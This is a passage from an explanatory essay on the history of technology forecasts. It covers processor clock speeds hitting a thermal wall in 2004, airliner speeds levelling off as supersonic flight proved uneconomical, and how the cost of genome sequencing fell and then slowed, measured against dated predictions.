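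The public also saw projections that looked like data. The chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* in Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* uses values from the roadmap's 2002 update for 2001 to 2016, though most of those years were still in the future when the book was published.

Intel had some grounds for optimism in 2002. It had just doubled the Pentium 4's speed in two years, from 1.5 GHz to 3.06 GHz, and engineers had overcome earlier obstacles that looked just as serious. People had also wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law many times. But a forecaster who took Borkar's calculation seriously should have asked how a 10 GHz chip would stay cool, because the roadmap relied entirely on lowering the voltage to a level that leakage made very hard to reach.

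### Intel gives up the race in 2004

Intel released Prescott, a new version of the Pentium 4, in early 2004. It had expected Prescott to reach 5 GHz and its successors to come close to 10 GHz. Prescott's transistors were smaller than those of the previous Pentium 4, which in earlier generations would have meant a large jump in speed. But Prescott ran very hot, and after many revisions it reached only 3.8 GHz.

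In May 2004 Intel cancelled two chips in development, Tejas and Jayhawk, and acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall". It decided to put two processor cores on each chip instead of making a single core faster. Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said "Classical scaling is dead," according to the Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), which summarises a *New York Times* report.

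Intel had planned to sell a 4 GHz Pentium 4 by the end of 2004. In August it postponed the chip to early 2005, and in October it cancelled it, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004). Its fastest processor then ran at 3.6 GHz. Intel released a 3.8 GHz model in November and never released a faster Pentium 4. Clock speed had doubled in the two years to November 2002, but it rose by only about a quarter in the next two.

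### Was it physics or a bad design?

AnandTech argued in 2005 that Prescott's failure did not prove that single fast cores had no future. Intel had chosen an extremely deep pipeline, and the circuits needed to run it leaked a lot of power. AMD's Athlon 64 processors had much less trouble with leakage, although they had only about 15% fewer transistors. Intel also expected a new, better insulating material to cut leakage through the gate by more than a hundredfold, and AnandTech predicted that leakage would soon be a nuisance rather than a major concern.

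This was partly right. A less extreme design would have run cooler, and 4 GHz was not a physical limit. By 2014 some of IBM's server processors ran at more than 5 GHz, though server buyers can pay for better cooling than home computer buyers can. But clock speeds didn't return to their old growth after Intel introduced the new insulator and abandoned the deep pipeline. The insulator stopped current from passing through the gate, but transistors still leaked when they were off, so designers still could not lower the threshold much. Intel's design explains why the Pentium 4 failed so abruptly, but not why every other chip maker's clock speeds levelled off too.

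Later editions of the roadmap reflected this slowdown. Kogge's lecture includes projections from 2013 in which clock speed rises about 4% a year, from 4.4 GHz in 2015 to 6.2 GHz in 2024. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 could reach 6.2 GHz, though only in short bursts. That is growth of about 2.5% a year from 3.8 GHz in 2004.

### More transistors and more cores

Chip makers kept fitting more transistors on each chip and used many of them for extra cores. Semiconductor Engineering compares the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 with Intel's 4.0 GHz desktop chip of 2014. The newer chip had about 1.4 billion transistors instead of 125 million, and four cores instead of one. It also included a graphics processor, yet was rated at 88 watts, compared with 115 for the Pentium 4.

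Adding cores uses power more efficiently than raising the clock speed. Suppose a designer adds a second, identical core and lowers the frequency and voltage of both by 20%. Each core then uses 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.51 of the original switching power, so the pair uses about as much as the single core did but can do 60% more work.

Software only benefits if it can divide its work between the cores. A program that can split all its work evenly between those two slower cores finishes in 63% of the original time. One that can split only half its work finishes in 94%, and one that can't split any takes 25% longer than before. Until 2004 most programs ran faster on each new processor without changes, but afterwards programmers often had to rewrite them to get much of the gain.

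The end of rising clock speeds affected large scientific computers least, because their programs already ran on many processors. Kogge examined the world's ten fastest supercomputers over about two decades. Their clock speeds flattened or fell after 2004, but the number of cores rose so quickly that total performance kept roughly doubling every year. A 2003 forecast that extrapolated the trend in supercomputer performance would have been fairly accurate for years, even if the forecaster had expected the gains to come from faster clocks.

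## Why did airliners stop getting faster after about 1970?

Airliners stopped getting faster because the next step was to fly faster than sound, and that cost more than most passengers would pay. Supersonic passenger flight was technically possible, and the Anglo-French Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But as with processor clock speeds, the extra performance was uneconomical. Public objection to noise shrank the market further, and public objection could also limit AI.

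### From the Ford Tri-Motor to Concorde

The figures below come from the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* (1980). The last column multiplies seats by cruise speed to give a rough measure of how much transport an aircraft provides per hour.

| Aircraft | Introduced | Seats | Cruise speed (mph) | Seat-miles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Tri-Motor | 1926 | 12 | 115 | 1,380 |
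| Handley Page | 1931 | 38 | 127 | 4,826 |
| Lockheed Orion | 1931 | 6 | 224 | 1,344 |
| Douglas DC-2 | 1934 | 14 | 160 | 2,240 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 21 | 180 | 3,780 |
| Convair 240 | 1948 | 40 | 270 | 10,800 |
| Douglas DC-6 | 1948 | 58 | 300 | 17,400 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 122 | 525 | 64,050 |
| Douglas DC-8-61 | 1967 | 251 | 600 | 150,600 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 405 | 575 | 232,875 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 90 | 1,300 | 117,000 |

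Airliners' cruise speed rose from 115 mph in 1926 to 525 mph in 1958, about 4.9% a year. At that rate it would have reached about 1,230 mph in 1976, the year Concorde entered service at 1,300 mph. Manufacturers had therefore matched the trend, but almost all airlines kept buying aircraft that flew at the speed of the 707. If the trend had continued, airliners would cruise at about 13,000 mph in 2026.

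From 1958 to 1970, cruise speed rose by only 10% while the number of seats more than tripled. The 747 provided 3.6 times as much transport per hour as the 707, and nearly all of the increase came from its size. The Lockheed Orion, an early airliner that favored speed over size, flew almost twice as fast as the Tri-Motor but had half as many seats, so it provided slightly less transport per hour.

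### The sound barrier and the fuel bill

Sound travels at about 660 mph in the cold air at cruising altitude. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound, and the 747 cruises a little below Mach 0.9.

Pressure waves travel ahead of a slow aircraft at the speed of sound, so the air starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives. Near Mach 1, the aircraft catches up with these waves. They pile up into shock waves, which take a lot of energy to create, so drag rises steeply. The rise begins below Mach 1 because air speeds up as it passes over the wing and reaches the speed of sound before the aircraft does.

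Designers therefore couldn't keep adding speed in small steps. In a paper from around 1960, *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, the Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg dismissed speeds just above Mach 1 because efficiency drops abruptly there. They thought the choice was between Mach 2 and Mach 3. Slightly above Mach 2, designers would also have to replace aluminium with steel and titanium, which can withstand more heat.

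The Breguet range equation relates these properties to fuel:

range = (V / c) × (L / D) × ln(W₀ / W₁)

V is speed, and c is how many pounds of fuel the engines burn per hour for each pound of thrust. L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, or how many pounds the wings hold up for each pound of drag. W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, and the difference is the fuel burned. The table below applies the equation to a flight of 3,600 miles, about the distance from New York to Paris. The lift-to-drag ratios and fuel rates are assumed round numbers, close to those usually given for the 747 and Concorde.

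| | Subsonic | Supersonic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (V) | 575 mph | 1,300 mph |
| Fuel rate (c) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) | 17 | 7.5 |
| Fuel as a share of starting weight | 20% | 36% |
| Fuel per pound of weight on arrival | 0.25 pounds | 0.56 pounds |

Speed divided by fuel rate is almost the same in both columns, so the extra speed does little more than offset the engines' higher fuel rate. The lower lift-to-drag ratio more than doubles the fuel needed for each pound that arrives.

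The calculation leaves out the fuel for climbing and accelerating to Mach 2, and Concorde also weighed more per passenger than a 747. Goebel (2025), in *The Rise & Fall Of The SST*, puts its fuel use per passenger at 3.5 times the 747's. (SST stands for supersonic transport.)

Goodmanson and Romberg had been more hopeful. They expected jet engines to be so much more efficient at high speed that an aircraft at Mach 3.5 could cruise as far as a subsonic jet, although climbing and fuel reserves would cancel some of that advantage. But subsonic engines improved. The 747's large turbofans, which get most of their thrust by moving a lot of air relatively slowly, used much less fuel than earlier jet engines.

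### Why speed did not pay for itself

A faster aircraft can make more trips, so an airline gets more from each aircraft and each crew hour. In 1959 Robert Six, president of Continental Airlines, told stockholders that a supersonic airliner would cost about two and a half times as much as a subsonic jet but be more than three times as productive, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. By those figures, the aircraft cost per seat-mile would fall by at least a sixth.

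Both of Six's figures were too optimistic. By 1970, estimates based on American designs put the cost of building a supersonic airliner at 3.6 to 4 times that of an equivalent subsonic one. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a supersonic airliner would be only about twice as productive, because it would still spend time climbing, descending and waiting at airports. The cost of the aircraft per seat-mile would therefore be 80–100% higher. Some other costs would be lower, so the estimated increase in total operating cost was 35–45%. The productivity gain would be smaller on short routes, at only about 60% for 1,000 nautical miles.

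High costs also tended to push prices up further by reducing aircraft sales. In one estimate for the New York–Paris route in 1995, about 80% of passengers would choose a supersonic flight if it cost 25% more, but only about 35% would if it cost 75% more. With fewer passengers, airlines buy fewer aircraft, and manufacturers have to recover their development costs from fewer sales. Sales are also lower because each supersonic airliner does the work of two subsonic ones, so airlines need half as many for the same traffic.

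The 747 was hard to compete with. In early 1973, Time reported that Concorde's makers were asking $46 million for 108 to 128 seats, while a 747 with 375 seats cost $25 million. Concorde cost roughly six times as much per seat, or three times as much if it flew twice as many trips. It also had a shorter range. Goebel reports that Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) studied flights from San Francisco to Tokyo and found that Concorde would have to refuel in Honolulu and on Wake Island. A 747 could fly the route nonstop and would arrive first.

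### The forecasts of a supersonic fleet

The best-known forecast, from 1967, was for a market of 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. FlightGlobal attributes it to the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, but later reported only that it was presented at the association's technical conference. Airlines took delivery of 14 production Concordes, so the forecast was too high by a factor of almost 90. It was still far too high if the 17 Tu-144s built by the Soviet Union are counted.

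| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 450 supersonic airliners needed by 1975 (Goodmanson and Romberg) | Around 1960 | None carried paying passengers until 1976 |
| A Mach 3 airliner flying by 1970, with a market for hundreds (Douglas Aircraft) | 1961 | Douglas never built it |
| 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978 | 1967 | 14 Concordes delivered in all |
| At least 250 Concordes (British Aircraft Corporation) | 1967 | 14 delivered in all |

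Boeing acted on the same expectation. Joe Sutter, who led the 747's engineering, recalled that many people at Boeing and the airlines thought supersonic aircraft would soon take all of the 747's business. He had trouble getting engineers to work on it. Boeing put the flight deck above the main deck so that the 747 could load cargo through its nose when passengers no longer wanted it. By the late 1990s, Boeing had built about 1,200 of the planes, most of them to carry passengers.

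Overland flight bans, which some people blame for the failure of supersonic travel, don't explain why these forecasts were so wrong. Goodmanson and Romberg forecast 450 aircraft even after assuming that supersonic airliners would avoid populated land and leaving out routes where sonic booms would be a problem.

Forecasts of demand for supersonic airliners remained high even after Concorde failed commercially. The National Research Council's *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992) put the potential market at 600 to 1,500 new aircraft, based on what it called optimistic projections of passenger demand in 2000 and 2015. It assumed that fares would be only 10–20% higher than on subsonic flights and that the environmental problems would be solved. Neither condition was met, and NASA ended its high-speed research programme in 1999.

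### Had earlier forecasts underestimated speed?

There is little evidence that forecasters repeatedly underpredicted airliner speeds before 1970. The most direct claim comes from F. H. Clauser, in a 1967 National Academy of Sciences study that Deep Plum's *Conservatives* quotes. Clauser wrote that whenever anyone checked old forecasts of aircraft speed and size, engine power or radar range, they found that engineers had been too conservative. The passage gives no forecasts or figures, so it doesn't show how large the errors were or whether they concerned airliners.

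Other underpredictions from the period are better documented, but they concern air traffic and space travel. Goodmanson and Romberg found that US domestic air traffic was twice as high as a public agency had forecast seven years earlier. Shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the director of a leading planetarium predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. People reached space in 1961 and the Moon in 1969.

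Misses like these made bold forecasts seem sensible. In 1952 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein published a list of predictions for 2000 and warned that "cautious predictions are sure to be wrong", according to Gizmodo's *Robert Heinlein's predictions for the Year 2000 (from 1952)*. He expected travel at 1,000 mph for a cent a mile to be commonplace, according to Giant Freakin Robot's *Did Robert Heinlein's Predictions For The Year 2000 Pan Out?* Concorde easily exceeded that speed, but the fare that Pan Am considered charging in 1973 was about 15 cents a mile, roughly nine times Heinlein's figure after inflation.

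In 1961, the rocket engineer and research manager G. Harry Stine made a much bolder prediction in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. He plotted the highest speeds that people had reached on foot and by horse, ship, train, aircraft and rocket. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his curve bent upwards because each doubling took less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the second 10, the third 5 and so on, infinitely many fit into 40 years. Stine's curve became vertical in 1982, so he predicted near-infinite speeds by then and suspected that even this was too cautious.

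According to Stine, US Air Force researchers drew a similar curve in 1953 and correctly predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957, when Sputnik did. But he also noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle rose and then levelled off, and that aircraft speeds had begun to level off after reaching Mach 2 in the early 1950s. The combined curve kept rising only because people switched to a new kind of vehicle each time, and airlines had no use for the next one, the rocket. *PREDICTION*, a critique written about 35 years later, nevertheless finds in Stine's essay many of the main ideas behind the "singularity", the hypothesis that technological progress will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to foresee it.

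The biophysicist John Platt (1965) reached the opposite conclusion, declaring in *The Step to Man* that the acceleration of travel was finished. Jets could already take people almost anywhere within a day, he argued, so further speed would change their lives much less. He thought supersonic airliners wouldn't matter much, though he didn't predict that they would fail. Platt forecast travel better than Stine did, but his reasoning about computers was less successful. He thought they were approaching a limit set by the speed of light, and doubted that even much more powerful ones could change society as much as existing ones had.

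### The warnings before the oil shock

FlightGlobal dates the change in airlines' priorities to the fuel crisis of the early 1970s, but the main doubts about supersonic airliners were public before the oil shock began in October 1973. Expensive fuel did make supersonic flight less attractive. In a design study that the Office of Technology Assessment cites, doubling the price of fuel from its 1976 level raised operating costs by 33% for a supersonic airliner and 19% for a subsonic one. If the supersonic airliner had cost 40% more to operate than the subsonic one before the increase, it would cost about 56% more afterward.

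Around 1960, Goodmanson and Romberg expected fuel to make up about half the direct cost of operating a supersonic airliner. They also expected its sonic boom to break some windows and to exceed the level people had found objectionable in NASA tests. In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for about six months to test how people reacted to sonic booms, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

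Governments went ahead anyway, partly out of rivalry. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962. In June 1963 President Kennedy approved an American competitor, soon after Pan Am announced options on Concorde, as *Advice and Dissent* recounts. Boeing won the contract in 1967 with the 2707, a larger aircraft that was supposed to fly at Mach 2.7. Its movable wings proved too heavy, and Boeing had to redesign it with fixed ones. In 1966 Henri Ziegler, a French aircraft executive, described Concorde as a prestige project launched without working out detailed specifications with airlines. Taxpayers had spent about $1.8 billion developing Concorde by 1973. Concorde therefore fit the old speed trend more because governments would fund it than because airlines wanted it.

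In 1970 the US Senate voted 52–41 to stop funding the American supersonic airliner. House and Senate negotiators restored the money, but the Senate blocked their agreement on 29 December, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). Congress ended the funding on 24 March 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion. The National Research Council attributes the cancellation to doubts about the project's economics, its environmental effects and the state of the technology. The cancellation was a political decision, so it is weaker evidence about demand than a refusal by airlines to buy the aircraft would have been.

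That refusal came in early 1973, when Pan Am gave up its seven options on Concorde and Trans World Airlines announced that its managers would recommend letting its six expire. Pan Am had calculated that Concorde would burn two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, and it expected fuel prices to soar. It thought it might have to charge up to 20% more than first-class fares to cut a trip from seven hours to four, and it doubted that many people would pay. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also banned civil supersonic flight over US land that spring.

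By Goebel's count, airlines once held options on 78 Concordes and orders for 121 Boeing 2707s. These totals made demand look much stronger than it was, because an airline can give up an option more easily than an aircraft it has bought. Concorde's makers needed at least 150 sales to break even. Of the 14 aircraft that entered service, they sold nine at list price and practically gave the other five to British Airways and Air France.

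### What improved instead

Airlines got larger aircraft, then more efficient ones. By 1980, the Office of Technology Assessment saw limited room for aircraft to get even larger, because few routes had enough passengers to fill an 800-seat aircraft several times a day. It expected designers to concentrate on fuel, noise, maintenance and reliability. Range had also increased enough for long-haul jets to connect all the world's major cities.

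Airlines have also turned down smaller increases in speed. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, designed for Mach 0.98, about 15% faster than an ordinary long-haul jet. Boeing dropped the idea the following year and developed the 787, which flies at normal speeds but burns less fuel. FlightGlobal reports that many scheduled flight times have increased because airlines allow extra time for congestion.

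### Supersonic flight in late 2026

No supersonic airliner is in service in late 2026. The Colorado company Boom Supersonic is developing one, Overture, which would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 for about business-class fares. Boom's small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025. The company first ran the core of Overture's engine on 21 November 2026, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). It started developing its own engine in 2022, after Rolls-Royce left the project and other established manufacturers declined to take part.

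Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders, about as many as the 2707 had when Congress cancelled it. UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* describes Boom's agreements with airlines as conditional, though they include non-refundable deposits. In March, Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United, a Boom customer, put Overture's chances of ever entering commercial service at 50–50, and in October he said it would miss its 2029 target. Boom hopes to help pay for the airliner by first using the engine core in gas turbines that power AI data centres. In September it lost a $1.25 billion order for 29 of those turbines.

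The US may soon relax its ban on supersonic flight over land. An executive order of June 2025 told the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025, but the agency published only a proposal, in July 2026. Under the proposal, aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if their boom raised air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). During the 1960s programme, some people thought about 1 pound might be acceptable. The FAA aims to finish this rule and separate ones for take-off and landing noise by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The House passed a bill in March to allow such flights, and it is now before the Senate.

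The proposal relies on Mach cutoff, which gives only a modest increase in speed. Sound travels at about 760 mph in the warm air near the ground and 660 mph in the colder air at cruising altitude, so a boom bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft flies slower than about 760 mph, the boom turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air, this limits the aircraft to roughly Mach 1.15, about a third faster than a 747 but in the range that Goodmanson and Romberg rejected as inefficient. NASA and Lockheed Martin are testing another approach with the X-59, an experimental aircraft shaped to make its boom quieter. It recently reached Mach 1.53, according to UNIAN's *У США побудують новий "Конкорд"* (2026). A quieter boom could allow higher speeds over land, but it would not by itself reduce the fuel needed to reach them.

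## Did the fall in genome sequencing cost end or only slow?

The cost of sequencing a human genome is still falling, but much more slowly than it did from 2007 to 2011. The best record comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which collected costs from several large sequencing centres it funded. Its estimate fell from about $95 million per genome in September 2001 to about $525 in May 2022, when the series ends. That is a drop of about 180,000-fold, including a drop of about a thousandfold in the four years after October 2007.

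### What NHGRI measured

Human DNA contains about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters A, C, G and T, and sequencing means working out their order. No common method can read a genome from end to end, so laboratories break the DNA into short fragments, read those, and use a computer to piece the results together. Because the fragments come from random places and machines make mistakes, laboratories have to read each base several times on average, and this average is called coverage.

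NHGRI estimated the cost of a human genome from the centres' average cost per million bases (a megabase), whatever organism they were sequencing, rather than tracking what individual human genomes cost. It multiplied that average by 3,000 megabases and by the coverage a useful genome would need. It assumed 6-fold coverage for the older machines, which read 500–600 bases at a time, and 30-fold for most of the newer ones, which read only 75–150. In October 2007 a megabase cost $397.09, so a genome cost $397.09 × 3,000 × 6, or $7.15 million. Six months later a megabase cost $15.03, but a genome now needed five times as much data, so it cost $1.35 million. The cost per base had fallen by 96% and the cost per genome by 81%.

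The estimate includes labour, chemicals, electricity, administration, overheads, initial data processing and the cost of the machines spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, the development of new methods, computer equipment and nearly all analysis, including identifying how a person's genome differs from other people's. Real projects could therefore cost much more. In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio compare the October 2005 estimate of $13.8 million with the cost of the dog genome, which was published that year and is about the same size as a human genome. The dog genome cost around $30 million, though some of that money was spent earlier, when sequencing was more expensive.

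### The fall in five phases

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Rate of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 35% a year |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 82% a year |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 16% a year |
| April to October 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | 70% in six months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 12% a year |

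The final figure comes from Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's table lists $562 for May 2022, but its genome costs after 2015 seem to be shifted three rows relative to its costs per megabase. The series is not adjusted for inflation, as Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes. With that adjustment, the annual fall in the last phase would be about 15%.

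Sequencing costs had already been falling by about a third a year for 17 years when the steep phase began. NHGRI's workshop report *Sequencing and Re-Sequencing the Biome!* (2002) put the cost of a finished base at about $10 in 1990 and $0.09 in 2002, a fall of 32% a year, which is close to the 35% rate of the first phase. From October 2011 to May 2022, including the sudden drop in 2015, costs fell by 22% a year. That is slower than before 2007 and far slower than in the steep phase. But a genome still cost much less in May 2022 than the roughly $14,000 it would have cost if the 35% annual fall had continued after October 2007.

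### From hundreds of fragments to millions

Until 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing. A technician copies a DNA fragment many times in a mixture of ordinary bases and a few modified ones. A modified base stops the copy from growing and carries a dye whose colour shows which base it is. Because modified bases join at random points, the mixture ends up containing copies of every length. An electric field then pulls the copies through a thin tube, shortest first, and a detector records the colour at the end of each one, which gives the order of the bases.

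Each tube reads one fragment at a time, and a machine could handle at most a few hundred fragments at once. The 2002 workshop put the cost very roughly at $2 per read, half of it fixed. Covering a human genome 6 times takes 36 million reads of 500 bases each, which would cost $72 million at that price. That is close to NHGRI's estimate of $70 million for March 2002.

The newer method, massively parallel sequencing, reads millions of fragments together. In the version sold by Illumina, a company in San Diego, the process has five steps:

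1. A technician chops up the DNA and attaches the fragments to a glass surface.
2. Enzymes copy each fragment where it sits, forming a cluster of identical strands.
3. The machine washes dyed bases over the surface. One base joins each growing strand and blocks the next.
4. A camera photographs the whole surface, and the colour of each cluster shows which base has joined.
5. Chemicals remove the dye and the block, and the machine returns to step 3.

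After 100 rounds, every cluster has yielded 100 bases. Covering a genome 30 times takes 900 million reads of that length, 25 times as many as with Sanger sequencing, but all the clusters share the same chemicals and photographs. In 2004 a good draft of a human-sized genome took 100 Sanger machines three to four months and cost about $10 million, according to NHGRI's *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010). By 2010 one new machine could produce one in about a week for about $20,000.

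Short reads are hard to assemble from scratch, so laboratories usually match them against an existing human genome. The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, spent about $450 million sequencing the first human genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio therefore say the $1,000 genome is really "the $1000 alignment".

NHGRI's chart makes the change look more sudden than it was. The first massively parallel machine went on sale in 2005, but NHGRI used only the costs of Sanger sequencing until the end of 2007. Illumina (2025) says a genome cost around $1 million on the early machines made by Solexa, which it bought in 2007. NHGRI's estimate did not fall that low until mid-2008. Some of the steep fall in the chart probably reflects progress made before NHGRI began counting the new machines.

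### Did forecasters underpredict the fall?

Forecasters underpredicted the fall at least once, but not repeatedly. The table compares dated forecasts and targets with NHGRI's series.

| Date | Forecast or target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 100-fold fall possible in five years | 7-fold in five years, 100-fold in just over six |
| February 2004 | $1,000 within ten years (target) | About $4,000 in January 2014, below $1,000 in 2019 |
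| October 2004 | $100,000 within five years (target) | Reached between July and October 2009 |
| June 2005 | Perhaps 10-fold fall, timing uncertain | 22-fold in three years, 520-fold in five |
| August 2010 | $1,000 in three to five years (press reports) | $1,363 in July 2015, below $1,000 in 2019 |

The targets come from a grant programme that NHGRI started in 2004 to develop cheaper methods. Anderson's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* reported that a genome then cost $10–50 million and that the agency hoped to cut this 10,000-fold in a decade. The cost fell about 7,200-fold from January 2004 to January 2014, which is close to that goal. NHGRI was just as accurate about the intermediate target. In March 2005, GEN (2005) quoted its view that there was "strong potential" for some $100,000-genome technologies to be on or near the market in five years.

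NHGRI was paying researchers to reach these goals, so the goals are weaker evidence of foresight than independent forecasts would be. But they show that people in the field thought a fall of this size was possible. Participants in the 2002 workshop had already agreed that nothing in physics ruled out a $1,000 genome.

The clearest underestimate came just before the cost began to fall steeply. Scientists at a June 2005 meeting, described in NHGRI's *Workshop on the Future of the Large-Scale Sequencing Program* (2005), expected new technologies to make sequencing perhaps 10 times cheaper. They were right that the new technologies could matter within three years, but the fall in cost was much larger than they expected. Their estimate was also far below NHGRI's own target of a 160-fold fall from the cost at the time.

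Forecasts of output were also too low during the steep phase. In March 2009, *The Future of DNA Sequencing at the National Human Genome Research Institute* estimated that the capacity of the institute's centres would pass 30 trillion bases a year within 12 months, then grow about fivefold the following year. The centres produced about 65 trillion bases in the year to April 2010 and 225 trillion in the year after, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's figures.

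Then forecasts became too optimistic. The press reports of 2010 allowed for some slowing from the previous year's 71% fall, which would have led to a $1,000 genome by spring 2013 if it had continued at that rate. Their forecast dates were still too early by NHGRI's measure. Extrapolating the rate of the whole steep phase forward from October 2011 would have given a $1,000 genome by the end of 2012 and a $1 genome in early 2017. NHGRI was also too optimistic about the next few years. In a fact sheet written around 2016, it said that innovation did not appear to be slowing and that readers could expect further reductions, but the cost was $1,245 in October 2015 and still above $1,200 three years later.

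Sequencing became famous for beating a comparison line on NHGRI's chart, which shows what the cost would have been if it had halved every two years, following Moore's law. That line would reach about $74,000 in May 2022, 140 times the actual cost. The line was an illustration borrowed from the computer industry, and nobody at NHGRI offered it as a forecast of sequencing costs, so this record differs from the IEA's record on solar power.

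### When did the $1,000 genome arrive?

The answer depends on which costs are included. In January 2014, Illumina (2014) announced the "world's first $1,000 genome" with its new HiSeq X Ten system. NHGRI's estimate that month was $4,008, partly because no centre had received the machines yet.

Illumina's $1,000 figure covered preparing samples and running the machine, but BioNews noted that it left out data analysis and overheads such as electricity. Bio-IT World's *2014's Turning Points in Genomics* (2015) said that electricity and fair pay for technicians would almost certainly take the total above $1,000. Once NHGRI's centres were using the new machines, the full cost was $1,363 in July 2015 and $1,245 in October, or 25–36% more than advertised. Illumina advertised the $1,000 price almost exactly ten years after NHGRI set its target, and the full cost took about five years longer to fall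 that far.

### Why did the fall slow down?

Much of the steep fall was a one-time gain. A laboratory can switch only once from reading hundreds of fragments at a time to reading millions, and further cost reductions then depend on improvements to the new method. The slowdown began before the steep phase ended, with costs falling by 89% a year until January 2010 and then by 64% a year until October 2011.

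Anyone could have seen this risk, because NHGRI said publicly that its centres had changed methods in January 2008. It was much harder to know whether another new method would soon follow. In 2010 NHGRI was funding "third-generation" machines to reach $1,000 per genome, including some that would read DNA electrically as it passed through a tiny hole called a nanopore. Illumina instead reached that price by improving the existing method. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that the chemistry behind the 2015 drop was largely unchanged and that the gain came from running many machines in parallel. The existing method evidently still had room to improve while costs were falling slowly from 2011 to 2015, so its limits can't fully explain the slowdown.

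A lack of competition probably contributed. Illumina's machines soon did most of the centres' sequencing, and at the beginning of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures for the two rival types of machine. Illumina still had around 80% of the world market in 2022, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code* (2022). NHGRI's cost figures include the prices that centres pay their suppliers, so they would not fall if Illumina cut its own costs but kept its prices the same.

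The events of 2022 support this explanation. Some of Illumina's patents were expiring, a legal settlement let the Chinese manufacturer MGI sell its machines in the United States, and start-ups announced cheaper systems. That September, Illumina announced machines that it said would cut the price of sequencing a genome from about $600 to $200. But it must have begun developing them years earlier, so competition may have done more to lower the price than to advance the technology. The drop in 2015 also shows that a dominant supplier will sometimes cut prices sharply. Illumina sold the machines behind that drop only in sets of ten or more, at $1 million each, so small laboratories could not get the lower cost. By 2013, a forecaster could have seen the market becoming concentrated, but costs had already begun to level off.

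Labour and overheads can also slow the fall in total cost, even if the technology keeps improving at the same rate. Suppose a genome costs $10,000, of which $9,500 is for chemicals and machines and $500 is for staff and overheads. If chemicals and machines get 80% cheaper each year and the other costs stay the same, the total drops to $2,400, then $880, $576 and $515. The annual fall shrinks from 76% in the first year to 11% in the fourth. In practice, staff costs per genome fall too, because one technician can process more samples on a faster machine.

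The 2009 workshop warned that analysis and computing would take up a growing share of total costs as data became cheaper. The warning was correct, but NHGRI's series leaves out most of that work, so these costs can't explain much of the slowdown in the series. They do mean that the cost of a genome a doctor can use has fallen less than the cost shown in NHGRI's famous chart. The workshop also foresaw that samples would be a constraint. Bio-IT World reported that most early users of the HiSeq X Ten were struggling to find enough of them, and leaving such an expensive machine idle raises the cost of each genome it sequences.

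Slower growth in output also accounts for some of the change. The centres' cumulative output grew about 870-fold in the four years to October 2011, but only about 40-fold over the next decade. For each doubling of output, the cost per base fell by about 58% in the first period and 40% in the second. Even 40% is well above the 20–25% typical of solar panels. These figures don't show that higher output caused the savings, because they cover only NHGRI's centres and because a centre with a fixed budget produces more when costs fall.

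### Prices since 2022

NHGRI's series has no successor, so the evidence since 2022 consists mainly of suppliers' claims. In May 2022 Ultima Genomics, a Californian start-up, claimed a $100 genome for a machine that replaces the usual glass surface with a spinning silicon wafer. In August 2025 Illumina put the price of a genome at around $200. In February 2026 another start-up, Element Biosciences, announced a $100 genome, half the price on Illumina's machine, according to Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina* (2026). Element's machine, VITARI, has a list price of $689,000, and the company planned to start shipping it in the second half of 2026, according to Hoodline's *San Diego Upstart Drops $100 Genome Bombshell on Illumina* (2026).

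A $100 genome may not be as accurate as a $200 one. Illumina (2025) compared its NovaSeq X with Ultima's machine and found that Ultima's made 6 times as many single-base errors and 22 times as many errors where bases were inserted or missing. It also complained that Ultima leaves 4.2% of the standard test genome out of its accuracy figures. Illumina has an obvious interest in this result, but advertised prices are hard to compare when companies measure accuracy on different parts of the genome.

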